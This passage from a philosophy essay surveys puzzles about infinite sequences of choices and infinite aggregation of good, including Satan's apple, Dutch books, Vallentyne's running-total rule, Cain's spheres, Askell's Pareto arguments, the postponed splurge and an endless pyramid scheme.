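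Arntzenius had an answer to this, a 2008 case in which the evidential theorist is the one who loses money. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether he will win it. Whichever he hears, an evidential theorist prefers the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if he wins and costs less if he loses. So he always backs the weaker team and can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a causal theorist ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

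An evidential theorist who could bind himself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so by the Binding Principle his losses don't count against his theory. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem filled the boxes before the causal theorist was born, the principle doesn't excuse the causal theorist's losses, because binding himself now can't change what is in the boxes. The principle that defends causal decision theory in Satan's case therefore weakens it against its main rival, evidential decision theory.

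Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because being able to bind yourself gives you extra options, so an Eve who can do it faces a different decision problem. A theory's good recommendations in that problem don't justify its recommendations in the original one. He accepts the weaker defense that a theory can't be faulted for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories can avoid Eve's disaster without it. Meacham's own "cohesive" rule evaluates complete strategies, which assign an answer to every possible decision, by the beliefs and values the person started with. At each moment it recommends what the best strategy prescribes, which is what Eve would have bound herself to do if she could.

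This seems right about the Binding Principle, but Eve needs more than the cohesive rule provides. The rule allows her to stop at some point but doesn't require her to, because for every piece there is an excellent strategy that includes taking it. Theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen do require her to stop if she planned in advance where to stop. The cohesive rule also has a drawback that Meacham acknowledges. Under the rule, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar should go there and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she arrives.

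### Can each choice be right and the series wrong?

Arntzenius and his colleagues reject any separate standard of rationality for whole sequences, because people only face particular decisions. They test this view on Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, and he is sure that none will influence later answers, so he is indifferent each time. He always says "0" and wins nothing.

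They argue that Fred may have made a mistake before the game began. If he could have formed an intention to keep saying "1", and that would have made winning more likely, it was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't, or if he formed it and it failed, he did nothing irrational. Someone who accepts standards of rationality for whole sequences can say instead that the run of zeros is irrational even though no single zero is. That seems a more natural description of Fred, but it is less useful to him because there is no point at which it requires him to say "1".

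Bartha, Barker and Hájek looked for a way for Eve to stop through deliberation alone. In their model, her first refusal ends the taking. She starts with a probability of taking each piece, given that she has taken all the earlier ones. She works out whether taking or refusing has the higher expected value, adjusts the probability in that direction, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing. The probability of taking a piece rises if she is sure to stop later, and falls if she will probably go on to take everything. They prove that the probabilities can stop changing only when each one is 0 or 1.

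One such resting point is a plan to take exactly 100 pieces. Eve refuses piece 101 because she is certain that taking it would lead her to take all the rest. She takes each of the first 100 because she is certain that she will refuse piece 101. Her expectations and choices therefore support each other. However, the same reasoning would support stopping at any other piece, and it works only if taking one piece too many really would lead her to take everything. It doesn't help adviser 37, whose refusal stops nobody else.

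In 2011 the philosopher Andrew Bacon published puzzles in which someone can respond rationally to any given choice but not to all of them. Imagine, for example, a series of offers with no first one, made at one minute, half a minute, a quarter of a minute after noon, and so on back towards noon. At each offer you say yes or no. You win a chocolate for saying yes if all your earlier answers were no, and for saying no if any earlier answer was yes. Every offer has a winning answer, and giving it never stops you from winning later.

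Yet nobody can win every chocolate. Suppose you did, and you said yes at some point. Then all your earlier answers must have been no. But you had not yet said yes at any of those earlier offers, so no was the wrong answer. If you never said yes, every answer was wrong for the same reason. Every pattern of answers loses infinitely many chocolates, so binding yourself would not help. You may therefore be able to follow a rule on any single occasion but not on all of them together.

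### Dutch books and money pumps

Philosophers often take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of irrationality. Arntzenius and his co-authors think the best argument for this is that someone who judges each bet favorable is committed to judging the whole package favorable, even though she can work out that it guarantees a loss. That argument needs a principle for moving from each bet to the whole package, and Satan's apple is a counterexample to the corresponding principle for ordinary deals, because Eve is right to judge each piece worth taking even though she would be wrong to take them all. They conclude that vulnerability to a Dutch book with infinitely many bets is not a sign of irrationality.

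Endless good offers matter for the foundations of probability. Suppose God picks one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel considers each equally likely, with an infinitesimal chance. Satan offers him a bet on every planet. On planet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God chose it and otherwise receives $1/2ⁿ. Each bet looks good to him, but if he takes them all, he must lose $2 on one, and his winnings on the others add up to less than $1. Gabriel's probabilities violate countable additivity, the rule that, for an endless list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A standard argument for the rule is that violating it exposes a person to a sure loss like Gabriel's. If a sure loss from infinitely many bets doesn't show that a person is irrational, this argument fails, and the rule has to rest on other grounds, such as the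 smoother mathematics it allows.

A similar problem arises for money pumps, in which a trader exploits someone's preferences through a series of swaps. Bartha and his co-authors conclude that if neither binding nor deliberation rescues Eve, her case shows that money-pump arguments are invalid.

In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales reaches a similar conclusion while defending causal decision theory. The arguments against the theory treat a series of choices as irrational if the chooser could foresee and avoid ending up worse off than under some alternative. But every series open to Eve is worse than some other, so by that standard she is irrational whatever she does. Bales rejects the reply that only losses relative to her starting point count, calling it mere bias towards the status quo. A better reply is that the losses differ in size. Eve forgoes only a crumb if she stops after a million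 pieces, but she loses the Garden if she takes them all. A standard that condemns both choices equally doesn't explain what is wrong with the second.

Defenders of the ordinary money pump can point out that circular preferences among A, B and C lead to a loss after just three swaps, with no infinite series involved. But infinity can matter even when there are only a few trades, as another case from Arntzenius and his colleagues shows. Bill Gates owns a lottery ticket that will turn out to be worth $1, $2, $4, $8 or some higher power of two, with probabilities that make its expected value infinite. For one cent, he can exchange it for a second ticket. If the first ticket is worth $1, the second is worth $2. Otherwise, the second is worth twice as much as the first with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. The exchange looks good whatever his ticket is worth. If it is worth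 $4, for example, the second is worth about $4.57 on average. He accepts, and the lottery officials then offer him, for another cent, a third ticket that stands in the same relation to the second. He accepts again, but the third ticket is his original one, so after two trades he is two cents poorer.

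## What does the puzzle show about adding up good without end?

Utilitarians judge an act by the total good it produces, which makes acts hard to compare if they produce good forever. In 1991 the philosopher Mark Nelson compared an act that produces one unit of good every minute forever with an act that produces two. Both totals are infinite, so a utilitarian seems to have no reason to prefer the second act, even though it looks better. As Askell (2018) recounts in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, Krister Segerberg had raised the same problem in 1976 with a company that lasts forever and could earn either 1 or 1,000,000 a year.

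In 1993 Peter Vallentyne proposed comparing running totals. One act produces more good than another if, from some date on, its running total is always higher, and an act is permissible if no alternative produces more. Suppose one act yields 1 unit a day for four days and 2 a day ever after, while another yields 3 a day for four days and then 1 a day. The first act is 8 units behind after day 4, draws level on day 12 and leads from day 13 on, so it produces more good. Landesman (1995), in a review of Vallentyne's *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, compares this to Achilles and the tortoise running laps for ever. We can call Achilles the winner once he has permanently passed the tortoise, even though the race never finishes.

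The rule depends on when the good arrives as well as how much there is. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, describes two sequences like 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. They differ only on the first date, so the first sequence stays one unit ahead forever. But the first is also a rearrangement of the second, since both contain infinitely many 0s and 1s.

### Good at every date, bad for every person

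In *Infinite Utility*, Cain (1995) found cases where the rule gives the wrong answer. In one, infinitely many immortal people live at fixed places in an infinite universe, with finitely many in any finite region. A sphere one foot across appears and widens by a foot a year. Everyone inside it suffers and everyone outside is happy. At any date the sphere contains finitely many people and infinitely many are still outside, so happiness always outweighs suffering. But the sphere eventually reaches each person, who then suffers for ever.

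The alternative is a sphere of happiness in a universe of suffering, where everyone suffers for a finite time and is then happy forever. Cain thinks the sphere of happiness is clearly better, but the sphere of suffering is better under Vallentyne's rule.

Cain's headache case shows that the trouble doesn't require immortals or infinitely many people alive at once. A world starts with one person, and its population triples at the end of every month. Everyone lives for eighty years and one month, with no headache in the first month and a constant headache for the remaining 960. If a month without a headache counts as +1 and a month with one as −1, each life is worth 1 − 960 = −959. But people in their first month always outnumber everyone else by at least two to one.

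| Month | People in their first month | Older people | Good minus bad | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 14 |

If everyone instead has a headache only in the first month, each life is worth +959, but the running total falls for ever. Vallentyne's rule therefore ranks the world in which every life is bad above this one.

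These cases work like the vase, with dates in place of steps and people in place of balls. The vase gains nine balls at every step, although each ball ends up outside. Similarly, the headache world gains happiness every month because new people add good months faster than older people live through their bad ones, yet each person ends up with a bad life. But rejecting supertasks doesn't remove the problem here, because we have to rank whole histories, as in Trumped.

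A table can represent the headache world, with a row for each person and a column for each month. Every row adds up to −959, and every column adds up to a positive number. The order of adding would make no difference if the absolute values of all the entries had a finite sum, but their sum is infinite.

A growing population isn't necessary either. *Infinite utility* (Jonsson 2021) describes a case called "Ordeal", in which one person is born in each period and lives for two. The first gets −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64. Every life is good on balance, but the total for each period is negative (−2, −4, −16 and so on) because each newcomer's suffering outweighs the older person's happiness.

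### Moving people between two spheres

The blog post *Infinite Spheres of Utility* (2006) presents a simpler version, which its author heard from graduate students at the Australian National University. Infinitely many immortals start in a sphere of bliss, and each day one of them moves permanently to a sphere of agony. In the reverse case, they all start in agony and one a day moves permanently to bliss. The post stipulates that everyone moves eventually. Without this condition, only the even-numbered people might move and the odd-numbered ones never would, just as balls stay in Ross's vase if only the multiples of ten come out.

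In a 2013 online discussion of the puzzle, one participant worked out a finite version in which everyone starts in bliss. If there are 1,000 people and they live for 100 days, most of them never move, and happy days outnumber miserable ones by about 90,000. If there are 100 people and they live for 1,000 days, miserable days outnumber happy ones by about 90,000. If there are as many people as days, the two roughly balance. So if we treat the infinite case as a limit of finite ones, the answer depends on whether the population or the lifespan grows faster, and the puzzle doesn't specify which. Another participant compared this to the two conflicting limits in the Ross–Littlewood vase.

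Others in the discussion objected that the puzzle isn't a limit of finite cases, because it describes infinitely many people, each with a definite moving day. That objection is fair, and it resembles the reason for following each ball in the vase. But following each ball answers the vase question because that question is about where the balls are. In this puzzle, nobody disputes where each person is on each day, and we still have to decide which history is better.

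### Should we compare people or dates?

A natural test is to ask which world you would rather be born into. In the two-sphere puzzle, you would choose to start in agony, because endless bliss would follow after a finite wait. *Infinite Spheres of Utility* objects that this begs the question by taking the viewpoint of a person rather than a date, and suggests imagining a benevolent God choosing from outside. A reader answered that you can't picture yourself as a time. This argument is better than it may sound, because happiness benefits the people who have it, not the dates on which they have it. Vallentyne himself, whom Jonsson quotes, wrote in 1995 that comparing worlds person by person better fits the spirit of traditional utilitarianism.

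Askell gives a case in which no life mixes good and bad periods. The same endless list of people will be born from frozen fertilized eggs, either three per generation with 1 unit of good each, or one per generation with 2 units. The faster schedule gives each generation 3 units instead of 2, but each person gets only half as much as under the slower one. There seems to be little reason to prefer the faster schedule.

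However, comparing lives often doesn't show which option is better. Cain returns to his spheres and supposes that everyone lives for exactly eighty years and that infinitely many people are alive at every moment. Then infinitely many people have good lives and infinitely many have bad ones, whichever sphere we choose. Here Cain finds the time-by-time ranking appealing, because it seems better to confine the suffering to the sphere than to have it everywhere else. He suggests that a utilitarian could compare lives first and use Vallentyne's rule in some of the cases this doesn't settle.

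Relativity causes a problem even for this limited role, because observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Cain imagines a series of good events worth 1 each and a series of bad events, the first worth −1/2 and the rest −1 each. For one observer, each good event coincides with the bad event of the same number, so the running total stays at +1/2. For another, the first bad event comes before all the good ones, and each good event then coincides with the next bad one, so the total stays at −1/2. Causing both series is therefore better than preventing them according to the first observer's total, but worse according to the second's. Cain tentatively suggests applying the rule only if all observers get the same result.

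Some philosophers compare totals within a region that grows through both space and time, to try to avoid relying on dates alone. This view, called Expansionism, ranks one world above another if its total is eventually higher however the region grows, provided it grows evenly. Askell shows that this does not rank Cain's spheres. A region that widens faster than the sphere takes in ever more people outside the sphere, which favors the sphere of suffering, while a region that widens more slowly favors the sphere of happiness.

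Askell rejects Expansionism because of a different case, in which two worlds each have infinitely many islands with four people on each. In Balmy, three of the four are happy, and in Blustery, only one is. The worlds contain the same people, arranged so that everyone who is happy in Balmy is also happy in Blustery, along with infinitely many others. This is possible because infinitely many happy people can be spread across the islands as thinly as needed. Under Expansionism, Balmy is better, although nobody is better off there. Askell favors Blustery because of the Pareto principle, by which a world is better if some of its people are better off and none are worse off.

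Her position implies that most pairs of infinite worlds can't be ranked, which is a serious drawback. This follows from combining the Pareto principle with three other assumptions: "at least as good as" is transitive, it doesn't depend on who the people are, and we can always swap in different people while keeping the pattern of lives the same. If the two island worlds had entirely different inhabitants, for example, neither would be better, even though one has three happy people on every island and the other has one.

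Jonsson tries to avoid this by comparing whoever is born at a given time in one world with whoever is born at that time in the other. He can then condemn using up a natural resource when this brings a few centuries of comfort followed by an eternity of hardship, even if the choice changes who is born. But his approach makes the order of births matter morally, which Askell finds implausible.

The same conflict arises with chances in place of dates. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, imagine a hotel with infinitely many guests. The owner can toss a coin until it lands heads and give every guest 2ⁿ units of happiness if that takes n tosses. Or he can give the guest in room n 2ⁿ units for certain. The gamble has infinite expected value for each guest, so it seems better for everyone. But if heads first comes on toss 3, the gamble gives everyone 8 units, while the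 fixed amounts would have given the guests in rooms 1 and 2 less and everyone from room 4 upwards more. Whichever toss first lands heads, the fixed amounts leave only finitely many guests worse off and infinitely many better off.

Hong and Russell prove that the conflict doesn't depend on infinite expectations. Under fairly weak assumptions about trading off people's gains and risks, the principle that a prospect is better if it is better for everyone conflicts with the principle that a prospect is better if it is certain to turn out better. One way to avoid the conflict is to hold that only the pattern of good and bad experiences matters, not who has them. This view would also answer Cain, but it implies that a change could make everyone happier without making the world better.

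### Benefits that wait for ever

Even if we could rank any two endless futures, there might be no best one to choose. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, considers a fund that grows while people in need wait for it. If the money doubles every 50 years and a dollar always does the same amount of good, spending it after 200 years does 16 times as much good as spending it now. Spending it after 1,000 years does about a million times as much, but if the trustees always wait, the money does no good.

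Vallentyne's rule doesn't help the trustees. Every spending date is worse than some later one, so his test of permissibility rules out spending the money on any date, and it also rules out keeping the money for ever. Landesman points out that this problem doesn't depend on infinite amounts of good, since spending on any date produces only a finite amount.

Spending a little each year is a sensible compromise, but there is no best share to spend either. Suppose a fund earns 20 per cent a year. If the trustees give away 10 per cent of it annually, it still grows by 10 per cent. If they give away only 5 per cent, it grows by 15 per cent, and after 23 years they have given more in total than they would have at 10 per cent. A smaller share always gives more in total eventually, unless it is zero, in which case nobody gets anything.

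Tjalling Koopmans met the same problem in the 1960s when he tried to find an economy's best rate of saving. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains how it arises. In the model, the population grows exponentially and the planner gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Society can save now and splurge later by running down its capital and consuming the proceeds. A later splurge benefits more people, so postponing it is always worthwhile, and in the limit society saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". In his model the paradox disappears if the planner gives equal weight to each period instead of each person. Counting people equally therefore causes the paradox here, although it gave the sensible answer in Cain's cases.

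Shiell proposes ruling out any plan in which consumption per person ever falls. Consumption has to fall after a splurge, so nobody has a reason to save for one. The best remaining plan raises consumption steadily towards the highest level that the economy can sustain for ever. Shiell accepts that this rule means giving up the Pareto principle, since it can forbid a splurge that would leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

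Rendall's *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* doubts that material investment pays off for so long, and asks whether we would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. It also argues that if we ought to invest nearly everything, so should every later generation. Everyone would then stay poor for ever, which no plausible theory could require. This is a good reason to reject the policy as a whole, but it doesn't settle when any particular generation should stop. The case against the endless deals in Trumped has the same limit.

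There are more practical replies. The world may get richer, so that a dollar does less good later. If the good a dollar does for the needy also halves every 50 years, waiting gains nothing. If humanity has a finite future, there is a last useful date to spend the money, though it may be very far off. The fund may also fail, and a risk of total loss of about 1.4 per cent a year is enough to cancel the growth. If the risk is smaller, waiting still does more good on average, even when the fund is unlikely to survive. At 1 per cent a year, for example, waiting 1,000 years does about 45 times as much good on average as spending now, but the chance of doing any good is only one in 23,000.

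### Double or nothing

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers, as *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) reports. The online essay *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox* quotes him as saying in the interview that he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears.

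Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 times the starting value, and the chance that anything survives is 0.12 per cent. After twenty, the figures are 1.49 times and about one in 700,000. All the expected value comes from the rare case where every round goes well, which after ten rounds means 1,024 Earths. The expected value grows with every round, but someone who never stops loses everything with probability 1, which is another discontinuity at infinity, like the one in McGee's bets.

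Bankman-Fried's main caveat was that the two Earths must not interact, because people from the first might have colonized the second anyway. The caveat matters because, at these odds, the first round is a bad bet if the second Earth adds less than about 96 per cent of the value of the first. But Cowen asked him to set the caveats aside, and pressed him on the chance of having anything left. The exchange appears on Cowen's blog under the title *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). A risk-neutral player could decide in advance to stop after ten rounds, but eleven would have a higher expected value. After the tenth, he has the same reason to continue as before, so unless something binds him to stop, he will go on until he loses.

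### A pyramid scheme in which everyone profits

Passing a loss along without end can also make it vanish. John Earman and John Norton described such a pyramid scheme in 1996, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it. Someone sells two shares in a business for $1,000 each. Each buyer borrows the money to pay, then splits the share in two and sells each half for $1,000, making a $1,000 profit. The four new buyers do the same, and so on.

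Total debts equal total profits after every round. After ten rounds, 1,024 people owe $1,000 each, and the earlier sellers have a combined profit of $1,024,000. If there are no more buyers at that point, those 1,024 people bear the whole loss. With an endless supply of buyers, each buyer gets out of debt one round after buying, so everyone ends in profit even though nobody has produced anything.

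The pyramid scheme tests how far we trust person-by-person comparison. Suppose each round takes a day and the scheme continues forever. Debts and profits cancel out every day, so the running total never rises above zero, and Vallentyne's rule gives no reason to prefer the scheme to no trading. But each person is in debt for at most one day and is at least $1,000 ahead from then on. Anyone who rejects the headache world because every life in it is bad has the same kind of reason to favor the scheme.
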